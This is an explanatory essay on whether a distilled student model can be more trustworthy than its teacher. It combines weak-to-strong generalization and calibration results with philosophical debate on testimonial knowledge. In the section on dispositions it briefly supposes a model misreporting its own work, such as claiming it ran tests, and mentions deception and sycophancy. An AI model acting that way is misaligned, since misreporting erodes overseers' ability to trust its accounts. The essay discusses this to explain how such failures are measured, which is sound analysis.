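# Can a student model become more trustworthy than the teacher whose outputs trained it?

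## What it means for a student model to be more trustworthy than its teacher

Developers of AI models often train one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher can also be a person or an earlier copy of the student. The student learns from its teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so it is not obvious that it could ever become the more reliable of the two. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question, whether a person can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it.

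*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) contains a typical case. The teacher, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has about half a billion adjustable numbers and was used to sort texts into categories. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, is about fourteen times larger and learned the task from the teacher's labels. On test texts that differed in kind from the training texts, the teacher was right 66.34% of the time and the student 67.69%. The large model reached 70.78% when the researchers trained it on the true categories, so training on the teacher's labels alone closed about 30% of the gap between the teacher and that result (a share that researchers call the performance gap recovered). The gain is small but larger than the variation between repeated runs. With a different training method in the same comparison, the student scored 64.44%, below its teacher.

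OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a plain-language account of the company's own experiments, explains that the gain is surprising because a strong model might simply learn to imitate every error its supervisor makes. It also explains that the strong model could do better because it may already have the ability from earlier training, in which case the labels only have to draw it out.

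### Basic terms

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It writes by using those probabilities to pick the next word or piece, adding it to the text, and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts to make the model's outputs fit a set of examples. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training afterwards on examples of a particular task. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "positive" for a film review. A label can also give a probability for each possible answer, such as 80% positive and 20% negative.

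Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. In the standard form, which *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) sets out, the developer looks for the student parameters θ that minimize the sum

Σₓ KL( p*(·|x) ‖ p(·|x, θ) )

over the training inputs x. Here p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero only when they agree exactly. The truth appears nowhere in this formula. A student that brought the sum down to zero would duplicate its teacher on those inputs, mistakes included, so a student that beats its teacher has to depart from it somewhere.

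### Four senses of "more trustworthy"

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, name three things that would make an AI system a trustworthy source of knowledge: demonstrable competence, claims that others can check and refute, and intellectual virtues such as honesty. For comparing a student with its teacher, it is more useful to divide trustworthiness slightly differently, into accuracy, calibration, dispositions and demonstrated reliability.

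Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, measured on questions whose true answers the tester knows. A student can be more accurate than its teacher overall and still miss questions the teacher got right. Suppose the teacher answers 66 of 100 questions correctly and the student answers 68. The student may have answered the same 66 correctly plus two more, or it may have missed eight of them and answered ten others correctly. In the second case, someone who mostly asks questions like those eight would be worse off switching to the student.

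A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each, about 90 should be right; if only 60 are, it is overconfident by 30 points. A less accurate model can be better calibrated than a more accurate one. A teacher that is right 60% of the time and 60% confident gives its user a fair idea of the risk of error, whereas a student that is right 70% of the time but 95% confident understates it.

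The standard distillation objective transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration, and a teacher's overconfidence can pass to the student, according to *Foundations of Reliable Inference*. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports a teacher that was on average 74.5% confident on multiple-choice questions but right on only 44.7% of them. A student trained on the teacher's output probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. Another student was trained on the predictions of a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activity and ignores its final answer. That student was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. Most of the overconfidence seems to have been in the teacher's output probabilities, and the student trained on the probe's predictions showed much less of it.

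There is a mathematical limit on how far a student's calibration can differ from its teacher's. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure calibration error on a scale from 0, which is perfect, to 2. They prove that the student's error lies within 2√(1 − e⁻ᵈ) of the teacher's, where d is the average KL divergence between the two models' outputs. At d = 0 the two errors are equal, but at d = 0.01 the bound already allows a difference of about 0.2 in either direction, so it is informative only for students that imitate their teachers closely.

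A teacher's calibration may matter for the student's accuracy as well. Across 17 teacher models, *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the teacher's calibration error correlated more strongly with the student's accuracy than the teacher's own accuracy did. This correlation does not establish that better calibration in the teacher made the students more accurate.

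A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, such as flattering a user or concealing a failure. A student could be more trustworthy than its teacher because it lacks one of the teacher's bad dispositions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the paper behind OpenAI's account, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish honesty, which is reporting what the model believes to be true, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is in fact true. A model could answer every question in a science exam correctly and still misreport its own work when a user asks whether it ran the tests. The exam would not reveal this because it gives the model no occasion to misreport its work. Researchers therefore measure dispositions separately. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described benchmarks and automated auditing tools for failures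 such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

A student may acquire some of these broader properties from its teacher but not others. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) tested whether fairness, robustness and privacy transfer from weak teachers to strong students. Fairness and robustness to hostile or unfamiliar inputs transferred much better when the researchers trained both models for the property in question. They found no sign that privacy transferred. Evidence that a student has acquired one good property is therefore weak evidence that it has acquired the others.

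Demonstrated reliability concerns the user's evidence more than the model. Someone who relies on an excellent but untested student gets true answers but has little warrant, or good grounds, for believing them. In this sense, a modest teacher with a long test record can be more trustworthy than a better student that nobody has examined. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with openly available models, notes of its own favourable results that even if a model generalizes in the desired direction, someone has to verify that it did, using a standard more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Experimenters can use the true answers, which they hold back for testing, but Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such answers for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

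More data without true answers does not, in general, show whether a student is more accurate than its teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two situations that nobody could tell apart without the true answers, however much unlabeled data they had, because the inputs, the teachers' labels and the resulting students are the same in both. The student's average squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

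### Gaining in one sense and losing in another

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on a task that involves using external software tools. The same model acted as both teacher and student. As teacher, it received each question with extra help, such as an expert's demonstration. Training then moved the answers it gave as student, when it received only the question, closer to those it would give with the help. Its accuracy without the help rose from 64.7% to 67.6%, but the chance that a right answer carried strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085.

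Ties probably account for much of the fall in the second figure, because the measure gives them no credit and the model's average stated confidence rose to 99.6%. The gap between average confidence and accuracy hardly changed (32.4 points before training and 32.0 after), but the user lost the ability to tell doubtful answers from safe ones, which matters to anyone with time to double-check only a few. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, another model of similar size, avoided this loss on the same task. Its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 67.6%, and its score for ranking answers rose from 0.351 to 0.503.

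Yao and colleagues also found that a less accurate model can be better calibrated. They had models judge which of two replies people had preferred in a dataset about harmlessness. The teacher, the smallest Pythia model at 70 million parameters, was the least accurate in its family and the best calibrated. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. When the researchers trained these students for longer on the teacher's labels, their calibration improved and their accuracy dropped, both moving toward the teacher's level, so closer imitation made the students more trustworthy in one respect and less in another.

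### Four training arrangements

In ordinary distillation, a large teacher trains a smaller student that is cheaper to run, and the aim is usually to lose as little performance as possible. But Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that many researchers have observed students outperforming their teachers. Four arrangements give the student some chance of doing so.

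In weak-to-strong training, a less capable teacher labels examples and a more capable student learns from those labels. Burns and colleagues had a model at the level of GPT-2 supervise GPT-4, as a stand-in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The set-up is still in use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and the larger Qwen3-4B-Base as the student.

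Self-distillation trains a model on the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. Teacher and student start with the same abilities, so any improvement must come from something other than a more capable teacher. In some versions, including the one Zhang and colleagues studied, the teacher receives information that the student does not.

Synthetic data are training examples written by a model rather than collected from people or the world. A developer can use them unfiltered or discard the bad ones first, for instance by running generated code to see whether it works. Model-written text may also end up in later models' training data without anyone planning it. Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to contribute heavily to the information environment they learn from.

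In amplification, a developer first gets better answers from a model than it would give unaided, by giving it more time, having several copies work together or providing outside tools. The developer then trains the model to give those answers directly. The teacher is the model with this help, and the student is the model without it. Another way to help the model is to split a hard problem into simpler ones, which Burns and colleagues list among the ways of using models to improve human supervision.

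### When is reliability added, and when are errors only carried over?

A teacher's mistake is an inherited error if the student repeats it, and a filtered error if it is in the training data but the student does not learn it. Li and Cai give a small mathematical example in which equally accurate teachers produce one student that is more accurate than they are and one that is less accurate. The teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, while the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The better student cannot represent the largest component of the teachers' error, so that component drops out in training. The worse student can represent it and learns it.

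The example assumes a simple kind of learner, but training on a teacher's outputs can also help or harm a full-sized language model. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) examined distillation during pretraining and found that most of the successful students became less confident while their predictions improved. They had moved probability away from confident wrong guesses. Students that relied heavily on a weak, half-billion-parameter teacher also became less confident, but their predictions got worse, so a drop in confidence alone could not show whether a student had improved.

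## Does testimony only pass knowledge on, or can it create it?

Philosophers asked an earlier version of this question about testimony, their term for telling someone something in speech or writing. People get much of their knowledge of history, science and one another this way. Philosophers who hold the transmission view think testimony can pass knowledge on but cannot create it, while those who hold the generation view think testimony can give a hearer knowledge that the speaker did not have.

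### The two claims of the transmission view

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Nick Leonard splits the transmission view into two claims, where p is whatever the speaker says.

- Necessity: a hearer knows p on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows p.
- Sufficiency: if a speaker knows p, and a hearer believes p on the basis of the speaker's testimony and has no undefeated reason for doubt, then the hearer comes to know p.

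Philosophers call a reason for doubt a defeater. It is undefeated if the hearer has nothing that answers it.

Suppose Gretchen tells a friend that the bakery is closed. If Gretchen has just seen the locked door, the friend normally comes to know that it is closed too. If she is only guessing and happens to be right, the friend's belief is true, but apparently only by luck. In *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, Graham and Bachman (2019) compare the hearer to a customer who has no money to pay a bar tab, and the speaker to a friend who can pay it only if she has money herself.

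One of the main motives for the view that testimony only passes knowledge on is an analogy with memory. People can know something just by remembering it only if they knew it earlier, and hearers seem to depend on speakers in the same way. Tyler Burge developed the analogy in "Content Preservation" (1993). Someone working through a long proof relies on memory for the earlier lines, but memory is not an extra premise of the proof. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge thinks the perception involved in taking in other people's statements works the same way. It keeps a belief available for others to use without adding to its content or justification.

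The analogy is open to doubt because some philosophers think that memory can create knowledge. For example, a woman might not believe what she sees because she has been falsely warned that her eyesight is unreliable. If she remembers what she saw years later and learns that the warning was false, she may come to know it only then.

John McDowell and Paul Faulkner have also defended versions of the necessity claim. Robert Audi (1997) accepts it for knowledge but not for justification. Justification here means good grounds for a belief, which even a false belief can have. If a librarian guesses the closing time but sounds sure, a visitor has good grounds for believing the answer, although the librarian has none. On Audi's view, the visitor has gained justification but not knowledge. To refute Audi, a critic therefore needs a case in which the hearer gains knowledge, not just justification.

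In a separate dispute, reductionists about testimony hold that hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, while their opponents hold that hearers may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to.

### Lackey's counterexamples

Jennifer Lackey is the best-known critic of the transmission view. *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (Lackey 1999) distinguishes two versions of the necessity claim. The strong version requires every speaker in a chain to know, while the weaker one requires this of at least the first speaker. Her book *Learning from Words* (2008) contains the standard versions of her cases.

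*On Testimony and Transmission*, by Carter and Nickel, quotes in full a case called Creationist Teacher. Stella, a devout fourth-grade teacher, believes in creationism on faith. She recognizes that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. Stella does not know this herself, because knowing something requires believing it and she does not believe it. If the children now know it, the necessity claim is false.

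A defender of the view that testimony only passes knowledge on can argue that Stella does believe in evolution. Jäger and Shackel (2025) note in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission* that some accounts tie belief closely to a person's view of the evidence. On those accounts, someone who sees the evidence for evolution as clearly as Stella does must believe in it. This reply does not help with Lackey's next case, because the speaker there believes everything she says.

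That case, Persistent Believer, also counts against the necessity claim. A neurosurgeon falsely tells Millicent that implants in her brain have made her vision unreliable. She has good reason to accept this and does accept it, but she goes on trusting her eyes. On her way out, with her eyes working perfectly, she sees a badger in a field, and later she tells her friend Bradley about it without mentioning the surgeon. Millicent does not know that there was a badger, because she has a strong reason to distrust her sight and nothing to counter it. Bradley has no such reason, and he has ample evidence that Millicent is trustworthy, so he does seem to know. If this is right, Bradley has also gained justification that Millicent lacked. Audi could accept that Bradley gained this justification, but not that he has knowledge.

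In Lackey's Consistent Liar case, the speaker has no true belief to pass on. After a head injury, Bertha compulsively lies about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon who cannot repair the damage secretly makes a second lesion that changes her beliefs in a matching way. Now when Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, and when she lies about it, she says "deer". The two faults cancel out, so nearly everything she says about animals is true. She tells Henry that she saw a deer nearby, and he believes her. Lackey concludes that Henry knows there was a deer, although Bertha believes there was a horse and is trying to mislead him.

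Lackey uses the case Compulsively Trusting to argue against the sufficiency claim. Bill is incapable of distrusting Sue. Sue, a reliable witness, tells him that she has seen an orca, and she knows that she has. Bill has no reason to doubt her, but he would have believed her just as readily even with overwhelming evidence that she was lying or that no orcas live in the area. Lackey concludes that Bill does not know that Sue saw an orca, although Sue knows it and he meets the other conditions.

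This is probably the least damaging of the four cases. Graham and Bachman point out that defenders of the sufficiency claim never meant it to cover hearers who believe irrationally. Graham's *Transferring Knowledge* explicitly limits the claim to sincere speakers and to hearers who are justified in accepting what they hear, and Bill may not be justified.

Cases in which the speaker is at fault are harder to dismiss. In one that Peter Graham adapts from Robert Nozick, a man visits his mother in hospital and tells her that his son is well. The boy is well at the moment, and his father knows it. But the boy has serious health problems, and his father would have said the same if he had been ill or even dead, to spare her the upset. She is reasonable to believe her son, but she does not seem to know that her grandson is well, because she could so easily have believed something false.

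### Reliable statements and safe beliefs

Lackey concludes from these cases that what a hearer can learn depends on whether the speaker's statement is a reliable sign of the truth. The speaker's own belief matters only to the extent that it affects that reliability. Bertha would rarely say "deer" unless there were a deer, even though her beliefs about animals are false. The father knows his son's condition, but he would have said the same thing whatever it was. Lackey calls this the statement view, in contrast to the belief view, on which hearers learn from what speakers believe.

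Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, accepts most of this but argues that reliability has to be assessed at the hearer's end. A belief has a safe basis, in his terms, if a person who formed beliefs in the same way in similar circumstances would not easily go wrong. Someone who decides by coin flip that 14 + 27 = 41 has a belief that could not be false, but its basis is unsafe because the same method could easily have produced a false belief.

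Graham uses two cases to separate this account from Lackey's. In Lucky Choice, which is Lackey's own, a visitor to Chicago asks the nearest passerby for directions. The passerby is reliable and answers correctly, but everyone else in that part of the city is a liar or incompetent. Her statement is a reliable sign of the truth, yet the visitor could easily have asked someone else and does not seem to know. In Color Inversion, Alan lives in Malibu and sees blue skies as yellow. He believes they are yellow, but he also has his color words reversed, so he tells his friend Eddie on the phone that the sky is "blue". Alan means, and so asserts, that the sky is yellow. Eddie misunderstands him and forms the true belief that it is blue, as he reliably would on any clear day. The table gives Graham's verdict on four cases and what each account implies about them.

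| Case | Does the hearer know, according to Graham? | If the speaker must know | If the statement must be reliable | If the hearer's basis must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father in hospital | No | Yes | No | No |
| Consistent Liar | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky Choice | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Color Inversion | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the last column matches all of Graham's verdicts. This is good evidence for the safe-basis account if one shares those verdicts, and weaker evidence otherwise. Graham acknowledges that the account relies on a disputed theory of knowledge. Lackey adds conditions about the hearer's surroundings that may already deal with Lucky Choice. Graham and Lackey still disagree about Color Inversion, where Lackey would not count Eddie's knowledge as testimonial because Alan never asserted that the sky was blue.

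### Must someone in the chain know?

Paul Faulkner replies to Creationist Teacher that the necessity claim was badly worded and should require only that someone earlier in the chain of speakers knew. Stella does not know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but the biologists behind her books do, and their knowledge reaches the children through her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contain a stricter version, on which the first speaker must know p by some means other than testimony.

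The reply has some appeal, because knowledge often travels through people who lack it. Carter and Nickel describe a father with laryngitis who has his eight-year-old son phone the internet provider and repeat the technician's instructions. The boy doesn't understand a word, but the father learns how to fix the router. Nobody would say the boy created the father's knowledge. Graham (2006), in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, agrees that Lackey's schoolteacher case doesn't refute the transmission view, because the knowledge still came from someone earlier in the chain.

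Lackey instead holds that the children know because Stella's words are reliable, and that no knowledge has to pass to them from the biologists. Creationist Teacher fits both explanations, because it includes both a reliable speaker and an earlier person who knows. Deciding between them would require a case with a reliable speaker where neither the speaker nor any earlier source knows.

Graham's Fossil case was designed to show testimony creating knowledge. A creationist teacher has mastered evolutionary theory, including how to read fossils, because the school requires it. On a field trip the teacher finds a fossil, correctly works out that a now-extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells the class. The teacher doesn't believe this, because creationism, as the teacher understands it, says the earth is younger than that. Nobody else has seen the fossil, so if the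 children know that the creature lived there, they are the first people to know it.

Carter and Nickel worry that a schoolteacher is not a practicing scientist and may not be following valid scientific methods. They first consider a creationist researcher, Bella, who finds fossils proving that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, writes a report that she does not believe and shows it only to Stella, who teaches the result. They discuss three objections that a defender of the chain principle could make:

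- The overdetermination objection is that Stella has other sources. Any introductory science book contains the same claim, and the people behind those books know it, so there is a knower in the chain after all.
- Audi's dilemma concerns what the children rely on. If they rely on Stella alone, they do not know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think that the school's teachers teach only truths, they know, but partly through that background knowledge and so not purely through testimony.
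- Sebastian Kletzl's indirect-testimony objection is that Stella is really reporting what other people have said. A lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* may say "p" for long stretches and mean "Plato says that p". In the same way, Stella is telling the class what biologists say, and she does know that they say it.

Carter and Nickel then construct a case, Grant Scholars, to avoid all three. A scientific theory predicts a particle that nobody has observed, and its existence would be strong evidence against a certain religious doctrine. A religious foundation gives large, unconditional grants to three excellent physicists who accept the doctrine and expect to find nothing. One of them observes the particle and submits the result to *Nature*, and the other two repeat the experiment as referees and confirm it. None of the three believes that the particle exists. Stella doesn't believe it either,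 but she teaches it in an elective high-school physics class, and her students come to believe it.

The result is new, so no textbook or other informed source backs Stella's testimony, and the overdetermination objection fails. Audi's dilemma is also much weaker, because Stella chose to teach this material and could have chosen something else. Carter and Nickel also borrow a broader reply from Graham. Nearly all pupils assume that their teachers tell them the truth, so if this assumption made their knowledge non-testimonial, hardly any classroom knowledge would be testimonial.

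Their answer to Kletzl is less convincing in one respect. They seem right that in a science class, unlike a class on Plato, students take the teacher to be stating facts, and that the teacher knows this and does not correct them. They add that even if Stella meant only "according to the physicist, the particle exists", she would not know that either, because the physicist does not believe it. But Kletzl's principle concerns what was asserted by the physicist, who did assert that the particle exists. A better answer may be that the students come to know that the particle exists, which nobody before them knew. Even if Stella knows that a physicist reported the particle, she does not thereby know that it exists.

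Carter and Nickel also give an example from outside science, rewriting *The Brothers Karamazov* so that Dmitri did kill his father. His fiancée, Katerina, is asked in court whether the evidence suggests he is guilty. She does not believe it does, but she can see what the court will conclude and answers yes. A member of the public who walks in just then learns from her that the evidence points to Dmitri. As in Grant Scholars, the speaker has the relevant evidence and speaks in a setting with recognized standards of proof, but her own standards keep her from believing what she says.

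In a 2013 postscript to "Content Preservation", Burge now allows that no single person in the chain need have the knowledge that the hearer gains, but he holds that the chain has it collectively. In Fossil, other people know what fossils of that kind show, and the teacher can interpret this one because of what they know. Burge compares this to long proofs and scientific explanations that no individual fully commands. Carter and Nickel count this as giving up the chain principle, but Leonard still lists Burge among its defenders. Both readings are understandable, because Burge still requires that the knowledge exist before the hearer gains it but no longer requires that any one person have it.

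Carter and Nickel suspect this is dogmatic. A scientific instrument that gives its readings in ordinary sentences can give its users knowledge, and nobody feels obliged to say the instrument knows anything. They see no reason to treat human speakers differently without an independent argument that someone in the chain of testimony must already have the knowledge.

### Is the hearer's knowledge really testimonial?

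Other defenders concede that Henry knows about the deer, or that the children know about the fossil, but deny that this is testimonial knowledge. Audi and Elizabeth Fricker point out that people can learn from a statement without relying on the speaker. In an example of Sanford Goldberg's, Susan knows that her patient Phillip is in a good mood only when the sun is out. When he comes in cheerful and says what a sunny day it is, she believes him because of his mood. She would have learned the same thing about the weather whatever he had said. If the hearers in the counterexamples also use the speaker's words as evidence, which they interpret with their own knowledge, the necessity claim does not apply to them.

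Graham replies that the hearers in his cases have no such background knowledge. The children in Fossil would think and react in exactly the same way if their teacher were replaced by someone of a different faith who believed the lesson, and if children ever rely on their teachers, these children do. This reply seems decisive for the cases as Graham describes them, but it leaves open whether the children know what they were taught.

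One could also reserve the phrase "testimonial knowledge" for knowledge that the speaker already had. The necessity claim would then be true by definition and would no longer conflict with anything Lackey believes. Lackey replies that if one theory explains what hearers learn both from speakers who know and from speakers who do not, there is little reason to classify the two cases differently.

Fricker and Faulkner have a more substantial argument. They hold that relying on a speaker partly involves believing that the speaker knows, and that a belief resting on a falsehood cannot be knowledge. Stella's pupils falsely believe that she knows about human evolution, so on this view they cannot gain knowledge of it by relying on her. The argument's weak point is its rule that knowledge cannot rest on a falsehood. A lecturer who counts 53 people when there are 52 still knows that 100 handouts will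 be enough. Graham and Bachman cite cases like this against the rule and add that it is not among the leading theories of knowledge today.

### What the hearer adds

In the schoolteacher cases, the speaker has everything needed for knowledge except the belief. In another of Graham's cases, the hearer supplies what is missing. Judy and Trudy are twins who work in a library. Susan, who has never heard of Trudy, sees Judy knock over a statue and tells her colleague Bill on the phone that Judy did it. Susan does not know that it was Judy, because Trudy was close by and might well have done it, and Susan could not have told them apart. Bill can tell them apart, and he was looking straight at Trudy when he heard the crash. Susan's report and Bill's observation together give him knowledge that neither would have given him alone.

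A bystander can play a similar part. In one of Goldberg's examples, Frank pours away any leftover milk at 7:30 each morning and puts the empty carton back in the fridge. Mary, a guest, sees the carton ten minutes later and tells her son that there is milk. There is, but only because Frank forgot to pour it out. Frank is in the kitchen and would have corrected her if the carton had been empty, so the boy could not easily have ended up with a false belief. Goldberg concludes that the boy knows and Mary does not. But Graham and Bachman point out that once Frank has had his chance to speak and has said nothing, his silence protects Mary's belief as much as the boy's.

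Jäger and Shackel argue that the hearer's contribution defeats both claims of the transmission view without any appeal to disputed stories. They assume that knowing something requires a certain minimum degree of confidence in it, and they work out how a hearer should adjust their confidence after hearing testimony. By Bayes' theorem, the hearer's new confidence should be

1 / (1 + b × x)

where b is the hearer's earlier odds against the statement, that is, the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true. The other quantity, x, is how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were false, divided by how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true. If the hearer treats the speaker's own confidence, q, as a measure of the speaker's reliability, x equals (1 − q) / q.

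Suppose that knowledge requires confidence of at least 4/5. The speaker's confidence is 3/5, so x is 2/3. The hearer starts at 8/11, or about 73%, so b is 3/8. Neither is confident enough to know. After the testimony, the hearer's confidence should be 1 / (1 + 3/8 × 2/3), which is 4/5. If the other conditions for knowledge hold, the hearer now knows and the speaker still does not.

The same formula also counts against sufficiency. If a hearer starts at odds of five to one against the statement, a speaker who is 90% confident, and so above the threshold, should raise the hearer's confidence only to about 64%. To raise it to 4/5, the speaker would have to be at least 20/21 confident, or about 95%. Jäger and Shackel mention a layperson who hears that glass is mostly empty space, and who has no particular reason to doubt the speaker but finds the idea very improbable because glass seems solid.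 A defender could reply that the apparent solidity of glass is itself a reason for doubt, in which case the sufficiency claim doesn't apply to this example.

The calculation shows how a hearer can end up better placed than the speaker, but it is less clear that testimony has created the knowledge. The hearer already had most of the confidence, and Audi could say that the resulting knowledge is only partly testimonial. The size of the gain also depends on whether the testimony gives the hearer new evidence. If the hearer's original 73% came from the same speaker, hearing the statement again should add little or nothing.

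Jäger and Shackel do not accept Lackey's statement view either. They think testimony normally works by revealing how confident the speaker is. In Creationist Teacher, the children are mistaken about what Stella believes, and they learn from her only because they rightly take her to be a reliable reporter of science.

### Transmission as one kind of testimony

John Greco defends the transmission of knowledge but denies that the necessity claim holds for all testimony. In *The Transmission of Knowledge* (2020), he compares generating knowledge to producing goods and transmitting it to distributing them. A mother who tells her three-year-old that there is milk in the refrigerator is distributing knowledge, and the child can simply believe her. A customer who hears from a used-car salesman that a car has never been in an accident needs some evidence that the salesman is honest, even if the salesman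 knows the claim is true and is speaking honestly. If the customer comes to know about the car, that is in large part because he has weighed the evidence himself.

In *What is Transmission?*, Greco (2015) traces the difference to the needs of groups that share information, such as families and research teams. These groups need strict standards for letting information in, to keep errors out. Once it is in, the standards for passing it around can be looser, because members need easy access to it. Greco compares this to a military base, which is harder to enter than to move around in. Testimony can either bring information into a group or pass it around within one. A police officer questioning a suspect is deciding what to let in and cannot simply take the suspect's word, whereas a pupil can normally take a teacher's.

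On Greco's account, a speaker transmits knowledge only if the speaker has it, the hearer believes on the basis of the testimony, and both meet the standards for distributing information. He can therefore accept that a hearer sometimes gains knowledge from the testimony of a speaker who lacks it, because he doesn't count this as transmission. Greco thus avoids the counterexamples to the necessity claim, but he has to give up the claim as a general account of how people learn from one another.

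In work from 2016 onward, Stephen Wright tries to keep more of the original view by starting from justification. A person can have good grounds for a claim without believing it. Stella has such grounds for what she teaches about evolution, and she teaches it because of them. Wright argues that these grounds pass to her pupils and that this explains their knowledge. His account also distinguishes speakers who say something because they know it from speakers who know it but would have said it anyway because it suited them.

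The idea that hearers inherit a speaker's grounds faces an objection involving two detectives, who each report that a theft had exactly one culprit. One has excellent evidence that Steph acted alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did, but neither mentions a name. Someone who hears both reports seems well justified in believing that there was one thief. But if the hearer had inherited both bodies of evidence, the two would conflict and together would not support that belief. Wright later held, in *Knowledge Transmission* (2019), that a hearer's belief can rest on the speaker's evidence but does not always do so.

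### What is left of the two views

Few philosophers have defended the sufficiency claim against the counterexamples in any detail, and many of its supporters had already hedged it with words like "normally". Graham and Bachman observe that its failure also weakens the necessity claim. If a hearer needs something more than a speaker who knows, that further thing might be enough even when the speaker doesn't know.

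Even some philosophers who once defended the claim that each speaker must know have given it up. A more plausible claim is that the materials for knowledge must exist somewhere in the chain, either as grounds that a speaker does not act on or as knowledge spread over several people. This covers the teachers and physicists who reject their own evidence and, with some stretching, Millicent and the badger. It does not easily cover Bertha, whose true statements come from two faults that cancel out. Charlie Pelling's case of an anxious farmer is even harder to cover. The farmer hears a rustle in the bushes and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land." He has no good grounds for this, since an animal could easily have made the noise. But Randy is there, and he could hardly have heard those words on the farm unless he was trespassing, so Pelling concludes that Randy now knows he is trespassing.

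The generation view is better supported, but only in a limited form. In all of its convincing cases, something still connects the hearer's belief to the facts, whether it is the speaker's evidence, the surgeon's second lesion, Bill's view of Trudy or the position of the farmer's land. No hearer in these cases gains knowledge from a speaker's guess alone. Fricker still argues that even a reliable connection is not enough unless the speaker knows, and she has constructed her own cases against Lackey and Graham.

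## Where a student's extra reliability could come from

The dispute about testimony carries over to models fairly directly, with the teacher's outputs as the speaker's statements and the student as the hearer. The fit is closest on Lackey's view, where what a hearer can learn depends on whether the statement is a reliable sign of the truth, whatever the speaker believes. In the simplest kind of training, the student gets only the teacher's labels, so the same labels give the same training however the teacher arrived at them.

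A student that fit any labels it was given, even random ones, would be like Lackey's compulsively trusting hearer, Bill, who would have believed Sue whatever she said. On the questions it trained on, that student would be exactly as accurate as its teacher, however bad the teacher was. A student that learns some labels more readily than others is closer to an ordinary hearer, who believes most of what people say but resists some of it.

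The comparison is inexact in one respect, because someone who hears that the bakery is closed comes to believe only that. A student learns from thousands of labels and then answers questions that none of them covered, so what it learns is more a way of answering questions than a list of facts. It may answer a new question correctly when its teacher would not, or make a mistake its teacher would avoid.

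### Models without beliefs

One objection to the whole comparison is that a model has no beliefs and only relays text. It would then be like the boy on the phone, who passes on the technician's knowledge about the router without having it himself. A defender of the transmission view can call the boy's words hearsay rather than testimony. Any reliability in a model's answers would likewise belong to the people who wrote its training text.

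But we can assess a model's reliability without settling whether it believes anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) judges a model's output by whether the system had good grounds for it. If a chatbot with no access to tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the statement is unjustified whether or not the chatbot believes it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction that the philosopher Miranda Fricker developed from Edward Craig's work, between informants, whom people hold to standards of sincerity, and mere sources of information. A thermometer is a mere source, so people check its calibration but not its honesty. Treating a teacher model as a mere source is enough for assessing its accuracy and calibration, but less satisfactory for assessing dispositions such as honesty, which are also part of trustworthiness.

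The objection is right that much of a model's reliability is second-hand. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a model trained on text can inherit the effects of corrections people made before or while writing it, but does not thereby gain a way to correct new errors. Reynolds compares two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated laboratory test can produce it, with logs and standards that would expose a mistake. A model working from text alone can produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports of that kind. The model's sentence may also be true, but the model has no way to find out if it is false.

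The comparison with the boy also fails once a student model answers new questions. The boy can only repeat what he hears, so he would be no help if the router developed a different fault.

### Knowledge from what is not known

The necessity claim about testimony is closely related to the principle of counter-closure in the theory of inference, which holds that if someone knows a conclusion and believes it solely because they competently inferred it from a premise, they must know the premise too. In *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio (2025) examines such principles as a general challenge to AI as a source of knowledge. If AI systems lack knowledge or understanding, it is unclear whether they can produce it in their users. The same challenge arises earlier, when a student model learns from a teacher that lacks knowledge.

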